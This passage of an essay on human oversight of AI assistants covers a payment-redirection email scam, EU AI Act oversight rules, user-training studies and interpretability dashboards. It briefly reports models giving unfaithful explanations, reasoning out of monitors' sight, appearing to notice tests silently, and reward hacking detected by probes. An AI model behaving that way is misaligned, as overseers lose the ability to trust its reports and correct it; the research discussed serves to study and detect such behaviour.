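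The assistant failed the tracking condition because it responded to the wording of an email rather than to the firm's reason for paying, which was that the firm owed the supplier money. It would have paid whoever sent the email. Nobody could have seen this from its record, because all such emails had been genuine until that Friday. The classifier's mistake was similarly hidden as long as the wolves stood in snow.

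The tracing condition may well have failed too. The developer's engineers probably know that the assistant can't reliably tell who sent an email, but expect customers to check. The owner accepts that the firm is responsible for its payments, but believes the assistant checks who sent each email.

The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues show what the bookkeeper lacked and how much a simple change would help. The product could hold any payment to changed bank details for two days and send her an alert.

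| Condition | On that Friday | With the two-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The money has gone before she can act | She can cancel the payment |
| Epistemic access | The log shows a routine payment to a known supplier | The alert shows the old and new details side by side |
| Self-control | She is skimming sixty log entries at the end of the week | She has one alert to deal with and two days to do it |
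| Fitting intentions | The owner judges her on how quickly she closes the month | The same |

The hold doesn't change the owner's incentives, which might still tempt her to approve the payment without checking it. But it greatly improves her position in the other three rows, even though she has learned nothing about language models. To use it well, she needs to know that thieves send false bank details and that she should ring the supplier on the number already on file, both of which experienced bookkeepers know.

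The person who added the hold, however, had to know that the assistant can be fooled about who sent an email. Good design still requires that knowledge, but it lets one person at the developer's office supply it for thousands of users, who then have to deal only with the part of the problem that belongs to their own work.

### What EU law expects

The EU's AI Act sets a higher standard for people who oversee systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. An assistant that matches invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

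Sterz and colleagues quote the list of what a provider must enable an overseer to do, from the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, she must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output;
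- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Most of what this list requires overseers to understand is how the system behaves. They have to know what it does badly, but the list doesn't mention how developers trained it or how it works internally. Article 26 also requires the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system, to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

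Sterz and colleagues find most of their own conditions in these rules, although the rules contain little about intentions. They criticise the list as a loose collection that mixes concrete items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding limitations. It also leaves out the system's input, which an overseer may need to understand just as much as its output. The item about overreliance looks especially weak given research cited by Green, in which people kept deferring to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to check them.

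None of this applies yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. Sterz and colleagues had warned in 2024 that relying on such standards put the oversight requirement at risk.

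The amendment also changed Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies whether or not a system is high-risk and so covers the bookkeeper's firm. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators reasoned that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small ones most. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

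A firm could therefore meet its duty by offering a sensible course, even if the bookkeeper learned very little from it. Supporters of the fourth position might not mind, since they never wanted her safety to depend on a course. But Article 14's requirements for stop buttons and overrides don't cover ordinary office assistants. For the products most people use, then, these two articles don't guarantee that users are informed or that the design is safe when they aren't.

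### Who sets the limits

Supporters of the fourth position can reply to the objection about responsibility by arguing that the person responsible for a system doesn't have to be its user. Sterz and colleagues allow several people, including the deployer, to share responsibility for the same risk if each has the power, knowledge and self-control to do something about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a designer who acted long before the accident to be responsible. In the case of the stolen £480, the developer could have known about the weakness and fixed it for every customer at once, so it seems fairer to start with the developer than with a bookkeeper skimming a log.

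Developers who carry the responsibility will also want to set the limits, and they may set them badly because they know the assistant but not the firm. A £500 cap is dangerously high for a small charity and too low to be useful to a builders' merchant. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep the defaults loose, because every hold and confirmation makes the product feel slower than a rival's. The owner knows the firm, but may understand the assistant no better than the bookkeeper does.

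Limits can also serve the interests of whoever sets them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, and they accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad ends. A developer might block the assistant from exporting the firm's records to a competitor's software and call this a security measure. The assistant would still be tracking the developer's reasons, and someone would be accountable for what it did.

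Green would let the public decide before a public agency puts an algorithm into use. A small firm buying software has no such process, but it can choose among products and change any settings the developer has left open. If a real supplier changes banks and threatens to stop deliveries unless the firm pays by noon, the bookkeeper will want to switch off the two-day hold. She can judge whether that is safe only if she knows why the hold is there.

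## Whether teaching people how the system works improves their control

In a short lesson, the bookkeeper could learn why the two-day hold exists and anything else her employer wants her to know about the assistant. Since 2025, several research groups have taught people about language models and then recorded what they did with one. Some of the lessons helped, but one mainly made students reject good advice, and in another experiment the people who knew more about the system left more mistakes in their work.

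### The cover-letter experiment

Those extra mistakes appeared in the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, in which all 48 people learned how to use a writing assistant and half also learned how it works. This experiment is the most direct test of the first position that uses a language model.

The assistant was a modified version of CoAuthor, an open-source program. Writers who pressed Tab got up to five suggestions for continuing their text, and could insert one or ignore them all. They could also steer the suggestions by typing in an instruction box. One group watched a four-minute video about these features. The other watched a nine-minute version, which also explained that a large language model wrote the suggestions and that the software filtered them before showing any. The longer video included examples of how the text in the editor and the instruction box affected the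 suggestions.

Everyone in the experiment had said beforehand that they knew little about such tools. They had 15 minutes, or 20 if they asked, to write an application of about 300 words for a customer-service job. Two of every five suggestions contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake.

The longer video taught people about the mechanism. Of those who saw it, 79% knew that the software filtered the suggestions, compared with 21% of the others. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, how often they accepted one, how heavily they edited it, how many instructions they gave or how much of the letter they wrote themselves. People who knew the mechanism wrote 58% of their letters' characters themselves, and the others wrote 61%.

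Grammarly, a commercial writing checker, flagged more mistakes per word in letters by people who knew the mechanism. The two groups' averages were 0.67 standard deviations apart (d = 0.67), so a random letter from this group would have more mistakes per word than one from the other group about 68% of the time. Human raters found no significant difference in the letters' relevance, flow or tone.

The researchers checked the logs to find out where the mistakes came from. In the group that knew the mechanism, 23% of the suggestions people accepted contained a planted mistake, compared with 15% in the other group, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .084). Relative to letter length, people who knew the mechanism accepted nearly twice as many flawed suggestions (p = .015), or roughly three in a 300-word letter instead of two. Someone choosing suggestions at random would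 have picked a flawed one 40% of the time, so both groups avoided most of the mistakes.

### Doubts about the extra mistakes

English was the native language of 67% of the people who saw the short video and 42% of those who saw the long one. Grammarly counts every mistake in a letter, including those the writer made without any help, so this imbalance could account for some of the difference. Rismani and colleagues controlled for native language when they analysed the accepted suggestions, and found that it had no significant effect. But the differences between the two groups weren't significant in that analysis either (p = .073 and .132), and they didn't report adjusting the Grammarly counts for native language.

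The analysis of accepted suggestions was also exploratory. The researchers ran it to explain an unexpected result and didn't correct for multiple comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely.

Their pilot study, unlike the main experiment, found a difference. Among its eight participants, 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned only how to use the assistant contained mistakes, compared with 11% for those who had also learned how it worked. Eight people are far too few to refute the main result. But the researchers based the size of the main experiment on the pilot's large effect (0.83), and an experiment of that size would miss a medium-sized effect (0.5) about half the time. The main result is therefore weak evidence that the two groups used the assistant in the same way.

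A bigger problem is that the lesson had almost nothing to do with the mistakes. The software planted them by telling the model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, to rewrite two suggestions with an error in each, and the lesson on the mechanism left this step out. Learning that a language model produces likely continuations would, if anything, lead people to expect good spelling. Hearing that the software filters the suggestions may have led them to think it had removed the bad ones. The lesson also failed Kieras and Bovair's condition for a mechanism to be worth knowing, which was that people could infer from it what to do. To catch "the customers was happy", a writer needs to know English and pay attention. The model is also old, and users of current assistants are more likely to meet a plausible false statement than a misspelt word.

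The kinds of instruction people gave the assistant didn't differ significantly between those who knew the mechanism and those who didn't. The lesson might still have helped people direct the assistant, because those who knew the mechanism tended to write fuller instructions. For example, they wrote "highlight using positive language that I am motivated and detail-oriented", where others wrote "use positive language". This difference appeared in only a few cases.

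Rismani and colleagues suggest that overtrust may explain the extra mistakes, because the explanation made the assistant seem more competent and so people relied on it more. They present this as one plausible reading, not a finding, and they didn't ask about trust in their survey. People who knew the mechanism rated the assistant easier to use (4.38 against 3.88 on a five-point scale), but the difference wasn't significant after a correction for testing several ratings. Both groups mostly disagreed that the suggestions were free of errors, with averages of 2.13 and 1.71 out of 5. All the participants had noticed mistakes, so they can't have had much faith in the assistant's spelling.

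Other explanations fit just as well. The researchers suggest that the better-informed group may have paid more attention to a suggestion's content than to its spelling. These participants may also have been tired after watching a video twice as long as the other group's. Five of the 24 failed a question about whether the assistant relied on AI, which everyone in the other group got right. The researchers think the longer video may have contributed.

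Some evidence from other studies makes overtrust more plausible. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. The study didn't teach participants about AI, however, so whatever had led some of them to learn about it may also have made them confident. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI described as having values, which suggests that a description can change reliance without explaining how the system works.

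The cover-letter experiment is reasonable evidence that learning how a system works doesn't by itself make people more watchful, but poor evidence that it makes them less watchful.

### Students who rejected good advice

A lesson can also cover how a system fails and how to check it. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested such a lesson with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. All of them read a brief introduction to ChatGPT, and 19 also read a longer text that took about three and a half extra minutes. The longer text explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word, gave examples of invented facts and faulty arithmetic, and warned that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong. It ended by advising students to ask a question several times, ask for the reasoning, and verify facts elsewhere.

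The students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Four of the answers were wrong. For each puzzle, students could use ChatGPT's answer or solve it themselves by choosing from four options.

| | Brief introduction only | Longer text as well |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the increase in rejecting correct advice was statistically significant. Across all eight puzzles, students who had read the longer text made the right choice about whether to use ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others.

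The paper's title is stronger than its evidence, because with so few students the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13 in how often students accepted wrong advice. Puppart and Aru mention two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance. One of the texts was just a warning that the system did worse on unfamiliar data. Those experiments used simulated AI systems, whereas the Estonian students saw real ChatGPT answers.

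The lesson also didn't suit the test. Students looking at a screenshot can't ask the question again or request more reasoning, so their main way to check an answer was to solve the puzzle themselves. They rejected wrong advice 69 times and then found the right answer 22 times, which is only a little better than guessing among four options. The measure of distrust is also flawed. It counted a student as ignoring good advice if she rejected ChatGPT's correct answer because she wanted to solve the puzzle herself. She then couldn't choose the right answer, because the researchers had removed it from the options.

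Puppart and Aru doubt that the students simply became averse to ChatGPT, because aversion should also have made them reject more of its wrong answers. But the students did reject slightly more wrong answers, and the experiment was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

There is other evidence that encouraging distrust can backfire. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with the help of an AI system whose advice got worse over time. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

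A lesson that makes people more suspicious of everything a system produces can help when the system is often wrong, but it does more harm as systems improve. Suppose a lesson changed the bookkeeper's behaviour as much as it changed the students', and that, as before, she saves 10 minutes by accepting a correct reconciliation and loses 90 by accepting a wrong one. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, then in 100 jobs she would reject about 17 more correct results and accept about 0.4 fewer wrong ones, so she would lose more than two hours overall. If the assistant were wrong half the time, as ChatGPT was in the experiment, the same change would save her almost four hours.

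### Practice in checking

The bookkeeper would do better to learn which results to doubt and what to do about them. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop meant to teach this to pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The workshop covered how language models generate text and why they make mistakes, and the class discussed common problems in the models' answers. Small groups then read a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked a further question if needed.

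Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended the workshop each worked through six science problems with a chatbot. Every problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The workshop's practice exercises had been on other subjects, so pupils couldn't just repeat what they had rehearsed.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
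| Accepted a prompt with missing information | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The difference for complete prompts was not significant, so there was no clear sign that the workshop had made pupils reject good prompts. Replacing a complete prompt with their own wording lowered the scores of pupils who hadn't attended by about 4 points out of 20. Workshop pupils could rewrite a good prompt without doing worse, since distrust does much less harm to people who can write an equally good replacement.

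This is the most encouraging of the teaching studies, but it has weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the workshop classes may already have been better at science. Pupils counted in the workshop group only if they attended on two days near the end of the school year, while the others had to attend on only one, which may have selected keener pupils for the workshop group. The other pupils had no alternative lesson, so any two hours spent using chatbots with a teacher might have worked as well. The gain in scores was small, and the average pupil still got little more than half marks. Deciding whether a prompt is complete is closer to directing a system than to noticing its mistakes, and the workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources.

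Learning to write better prompts doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. They asked 60 adults with little experience of chatbots to rank items by usefulness in imaginary survival emergencies, first alone and then with GPT-4o. People's first lists contained an average of 2.2 items that didn't belong, and the more such items a person listed, the more of them appeared in GPT-4o's advice.

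Halfway through, everyone watched a video about AI that warned of sycophancy. One group then learned general rules for writing clear prompts. The other learned to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence. Afterwards, GPT-4o was less likely to copy the exact positions that the second group had given to wrong items. But it repeated just as many of those items, and people's final rankings were no more accurate.

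Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that some of the repetition has little to do with agreement. Words already in the conversation become more likely in the reply, so an item the user has mentioned tends to come back. If the bookkeeper knows this, she can infer that she should ask which invoice a payment matches before saying which one she thinks it is. The training included similar advice, but the researchers have not yet analysed which participants followed it, so their result doesn't show whether the advice was useless or participants ignored it.

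### Playing a model in training

In Fan, Ge and colleagues' *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned how a language model is trained by playing the part of one in a game lasting about 15 minutes. They picked the next word in a sentence, copied sample answers to questions, then chose whichever of two acceptable replies would earn a higher reward. They saw their score change after each choice. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

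All 274 participants, adults in the United States, then interacted with an AI agent that tried to influence them. Some met an agent raising money for a children's charity, and others met one that would use any means to get money for no particular cause. The rest chose a hotel through a booking assistant that promoted certain hotels. Persuasion matters for control because an assistant that can talk a user into a decision is partly directing that user.

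People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of giving in. The agent with no cause got 32% of the comparison group to pay, and a reduction of that size would lower this to about 22%. The result was barely statistically significant (p = .045). The payments were also imaginary, although the researchers asked people to treat them as real.

Fan and colleagues expected the game to work by improving people's AI literacy or reducing their trust in AI. The game raised scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but people with higher scores weren't harder to persuade, and trust fell by similar amounts in both groups. The researchers don't know why the game worked.

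One possible explanation is that the game also taught people about persuasion. Players wrote persuasive messages about losing weight and saw how language models use emotional appeals and personal details. This alone might have made them more resistant, even without the lesson on training. A comparison group that learned about persuasion but not about training would have settled this, but a group that watched a history video can't.

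The game also reduced giving to the charity and bookings of the promoted hotels, though Fan and colleagues don't report a separate significance test for each setting. They acknowledge that such general resistance could also block persuasion that benefits people. They found some signs that players distinguished between requests. Among people who paid, players gave more to the charity than the comparison group did ($72 against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61). These averages exclude everyone who paid nothing, so they are weak evidence that people had learned to tell good requests from bad ones.

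### Lessons on particular failures

Someone who has learned where a system goes wrong should be able to doubt it in those places and trust it elsewhere. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, people learned descriptions of the questions that GPT-3.5-turbo tended to get wrong, but were no more accurate than before when they answered exam questions with its help. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

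They used two measures to decide whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the system's mistakes that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 matches. Fifty of the matches involve equal amounts, and the assistant gets 20 of those wrong and 30 right. The coverage of "equal amounts" is then 20/50, or 40%, and its error ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. A warning about "anything complicated" might cover more of the mistakes, but it would also apply to so many correct matches that it would waste her time.

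Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the system fails at least one time in three. On a large set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such patterns, together covering 38% of its mistakes. GPT-4o had only one, covering 11%, so a user who learned it perfectly would still meet almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's mistakes without warning. Lowering the threshold would cover more mistakes, but users would have to remember more patterns and would face more false alarms.

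Worthwhile patterns therefore existed, but Mozannar and colleagues' method didn't recover them well, so people in the earlier experiment may have learned inaccurate descriptions. The scoring also hid some of the benefit, because someone who rightly rejects a system's answer but can't solve the problem gets no credit for rejecting it, as when the Estonian students turned down wrong advice and then chose another wrong answer. Stringham and colleagues instead asked people to predict whether the model would succeed or fail. Teaching improved these predictions, even though it hadn't improved accuracy on the task.

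The bookkeeper would benefit from predictions like these because she can match an invoice by hand when she doesn't trust the assistant to do it. But a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may know that it is unreliable on the subject and have no better answer of her own.

### What the lessons contained

The lessons covered three topics: how the system works, how it fails, and how to check or question it. Most lessons combined at least two.

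| Study | Content of the lesson | What people did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Mechanism | Used the assistant much as others did; left more mistakes in their letters |
| Puppart and Aru | Mechanism, general failures and written tips for checking | Rejected more good advice; no clear change in accepting bad advice |
| Clerc and colleagues | Mechanism, general failures and practice in checking | Accepted fewer poor prompts, asked more follow-up questions and scored slightly higher |
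| Koyuturk and colleagues | Ways to counter sycophancy, compared with general prompting advice | Got advice that copied their errors less exactly; made no better decisions |
| Fan and colleagues | Mechanism and how language models persuade | Gave in less often, apparently to good causes as well as bad |
| Stringham and colleagues | Particular failures | Predicted failures better |

No experiment in the table shows that teaching people only how a language model works made them better at catching its mistakes. The closest result comes from the companion experiments, where a video about next-word prediction made people slightly warier of responses that contradicted themselves.

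General warnings about failure seem the most likely to produce indiscriminate distrust. The Estonian students read that ChatGPT's mistakes can appear unpredictably. That may well be true, but it gave them no way to tell which of the eight answers to doubt. Descriptions of particular failures avoid this problem, but they go out of date with each new model and may cover few of its mistakes.

The French workshop, which had people practice checking, got the best result, but we can't yet tell whether the practice caused it. The workshop also covered how models work and fail, and it lasted two hours, while most of the other lessons took minutes. To separate these influences, a study would have to randomly assign people to equally long lessons on how models work, on particular failures or on checking, and then give everyone the same task with the same system, which none of these studies did.

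How closely a lesson matched the test may matter more than the kind of content it taught. The French pupils practised judging prompts and were then tested on that skill. Fan and colleagues' players learned how language models persuade people and then met an agent trying to persuade them. By contrast, the letter writers learned about filtering but needed to spot bad grammar, and the Estonian students read about checks that they mostly couldn't carry out. This pattern fits Kieras and Bovair's condition, and the condition applies to lessons on failures and checking as much as to lessons on mechanisms. The pattern also suggests that a general course on AI would help the bookkeeper less than half an hour on how her own assistant handles payments, emails and long conversations.

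### Knowing the work, and keeping the habit

A user's knowledge of her own work may protect her more than knowledge of AI. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback reduced people's reliance on a consistently wrong assistant to about chance only when they had also been very confident in their own answers. But expertise gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

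People also differ in whether they check at all. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that some people searching for information with a chatbot always checked its answers and others never did, even when they had fact-checking tools. Lessons on how to check may do little for people who never check. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 students and found that AI literacy was related to how they relied on language models, while how much they relied on them was related to their beliefs about the tools' value and difficulty. Because it was a survey, it can't show that teaching students more would have changed how, or how much, they relied on the models.

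Asking staff what they learned doesn't show an employer whether a lesson worked. Among the French pupils, answers to questionnaires about AI didn't predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. The Estonian students said they had learned how ChatGPT worked and how to use it wisely, but then made slightly worse choices about when to use its answers. Studies of AI teaching often test only what people can explain. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), Finnish computing students trained small language models in their web browsers. The researchers analysed how the students explained strange output, but didn't test whether they would catch it in their own work. A firm that relies on a course to meet its AI literacy duty under EU law could learn more by planting a wrong match among the bookkeeper's invoices and seeing whether she finds it.

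The firm should also repeat the test some months later. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils two days after the lesson, and most of the other researchers tested people in the same session.

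## Whether explanations and views of the internals help

People forget lessons, so a product might do better to show the bookkeeper what she needs to know while she works. It could explain each match it makes, though an explanation is just more text from the same system. It could also measure the model's internals and show her part of what is happening there, such as a reading that suggests the model is unsure about a supplier. With such measurements, it could also give her a dial that changes the internals, perhaps to make the assistant more cautious.

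### A transparent formula

Evidence that transparency can backfire predates today's chat assistants. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some people saw only the model's inputs and its predicted price. Others also saw the formula, including how much each bathroom or square foot added to the price.

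People who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. People who could see the formula were also worse at spotting and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as pricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The researchers thought the extra numbers had overloaded them.

That formula described the model completely and accurately, which nobody can yet do for a language model. Even so, being able to predict what the model would do didn't help people notice when it was wrong.

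### Asking the system why

The bookkeeper can ask her assistant why it matched a payment to invoice 1041, and it will give a reason, but that reason may not be what produced the match. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave language models a few worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A. On new questions, the models leaned towards A, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

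Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products display it. This reasoning looks more trustworthy than an explanation the model gives afterwards, because the answer could depend on it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints in questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so about 39% of the time.

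Those models are old, but newer ones may reveal even less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor by reading its reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Specialists would still like a tool for determining whether a model's reasoning led to its answer or only justified one it had already settled on. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, lists this among the questions such a tool should answer, and the bookkeeper is unlikely to be able to answer it by reading the reasoning.

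An explanation could still be useful if it helped her predict what the assistant would do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested this. Suppose a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the answer is right, but the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers questions. The paper found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led to wrong predictions of this kind. Users have to judge an explanation mostly by how plausible it seems, but the more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate predictions.

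Some explanations are still useful because they give the user something to check. "I compared the records carefully" doesn't help the bookkeeper do that, but she can verify "The bank reference reads INV-1041" in five seconds. If it is true, the match is probably right, however the assistant arrived at it. If the assistant had given her the reference for each £480 payment, she could have caught the swap using what she already understands about payments, without learning anything about the model.

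### How a probe reads the internals

A display of the internals doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, the list has 5,120 numbers. Call this list h. A linear probe is a small formula that estimates from h whether something is true, for example whether the user is a child. It multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability:

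p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If h had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe's weights were 1.5 and 0.5, the score would be 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The probe would output a probability of 92%.

Researchers find the weights by training the probe on examples with known answers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They lacked real conversations labelled with these traits, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had an assigned trait. They added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation, recorded h at its last token, and adjusted the weights until the probe's estimates matched the labels. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on invented conversations held back from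 training.

This accuracy shows that h contains information about the user, but the chatbot might not use it. Chen and colleagues tested this by changing h and observing the replies. When they pushed h towards low socioeconomic status, the chatbot replied that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had previously suggested some. They asked 30 questions for each attribute and pushed h in opposite directions for each question. GPT-4 correctly identified which reply came from which direction for at least 93% of the questions.

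The directions that worked best for changing the replies were slightly less accurate than others for reading the attributes. With the directions from the most accurate probes, GPT-4 succeeded on 80% to 93% of the questions. Showing an attribute and letting users change it may therefore require different measurements.

### A dashboard for the user

Chen and colleagues put these probes into a dashboard beside a chat window. The dashboard showed what the chatbot appeared to assume about the user, with a percentage for each estimate. It updated as the conversation went on. The user could also lock an attribute, for example by setting gender to male, and have the chatbot answer again.

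Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking a chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot for one task, the chatbot with the display for another, and the full dashboard with its controls for the third. Most were students or researchers, and nine had doctorates, so they were not typical users.

After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about a user's age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right more often about men (70.4%) than about women (58.6%). Several people were surprised that a chatbot might have an internal model of them.

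A dashboard can accurately show what a chatbot has assumed about a user even when the assumption is wrong. One man never mentioned his gender, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had assumed he was a woman. The chatbot was also suggesting dresses. The researchers saw several similar cases. A user who wants to direct a chatbot needs to know what it has assumed, and the mistaken assumptions are the most useful to see.

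Nearly half the participants found biased answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three people got fuller answers after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman, also found the answers better with her gender set to male, and said it made her sad that those settings didn't match her own profile. People tended to trust the chatbot more when its assumptions about them were right, and often less after they found it stereotyping them.

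On a seven-point scale, participants rated their wish to see the chatbot's assumptions at 6.11 on average and their wish to use the controls at 6.00. They were also significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chatbot. Five said that seeing the chatbot's guesses about them was uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. But one of those seven pointed out that without the dashboard, users wouldn't know how much the chatbot had inferred.

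The researchers studied what people thought and discovered, but didn't measure whether anyone ended up with a better outfit or exercise plan. They also gave questionnaires only after the plain chatbot and after the full dashboard, so the ratings can't separate the benefit of seeing the assumptions from the benefit of being able to change them.

The interviews suggest that the display gave people an idea about what might be shaping the answers, and the controls let them test it. The man in the Maldives example could not have learned from the display alone that a lower status would shorten his trip by two days.

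### From numbers to sentences

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. A dashboard with dials for age and gender would not help the bookkeeper if her assistant interpreted "clear the old unmatched items" as an instruction to write them off.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method, developed at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the language model under study. The first turns the model's internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for recovering numbers close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

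The descriptions can include things nobody thought to ask about, such as a user's gender or occupation inferred from context. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions helped researchers find cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

They needed to because training directly rewards only the recovery of the numbers, not whether a description is faithful or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative as training went on. But a user who saw one beside her chat would face much the same problem as with an assistant's own explanation. It would be fluent and plausible, and she would have no second method for checking it.

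Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is still far from fully explaining how models work. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking models into understandable components and explaining how these work together. Lindsey reports that doing this completely has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has been easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

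This limits how much users can be expected to understand under the first position. They can learn how developers train a model and how an agent's context works, but nobody can teach them exactly what the internals are doing, because specialists don't know.

Specialists can still build something useful from partial knowledge of a model's internals, and users may benefit without seeing those internals. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company, which sells interpretability tools, found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and its probes can detect the signal while the model runs.

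Suppose a developer built a similar probe for doubtful invoice matches. Of 1,000 matches, 50 are wrong. The probe flags 40 of these, along with 95 of the 950 correct ones. The bookkeeper then has 135 matches to check instead of 1,000. About 30% of the flagged matches are wrong, so she should check them. Only 10 of the other 865 are wrong, so almost 99% are correct, well above the 90% at which a match is worth accepting unchecked. She can decide which matches to check without interpreting any numbers from inside the model.

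She does need to know roughly how many mistakes the probe misses. If she assumes that every unflagged match is correct, she will miss those ten errors. A developer could measure the miss rate and tell her, but would have to measure it again after each update, since a new model may represent uncertainty differently.

### Adding a direction

A dial acts on the internals through a method called steering. While the model is producing its answer, the software adds a second list of numbers to h:

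new h = h + a·v

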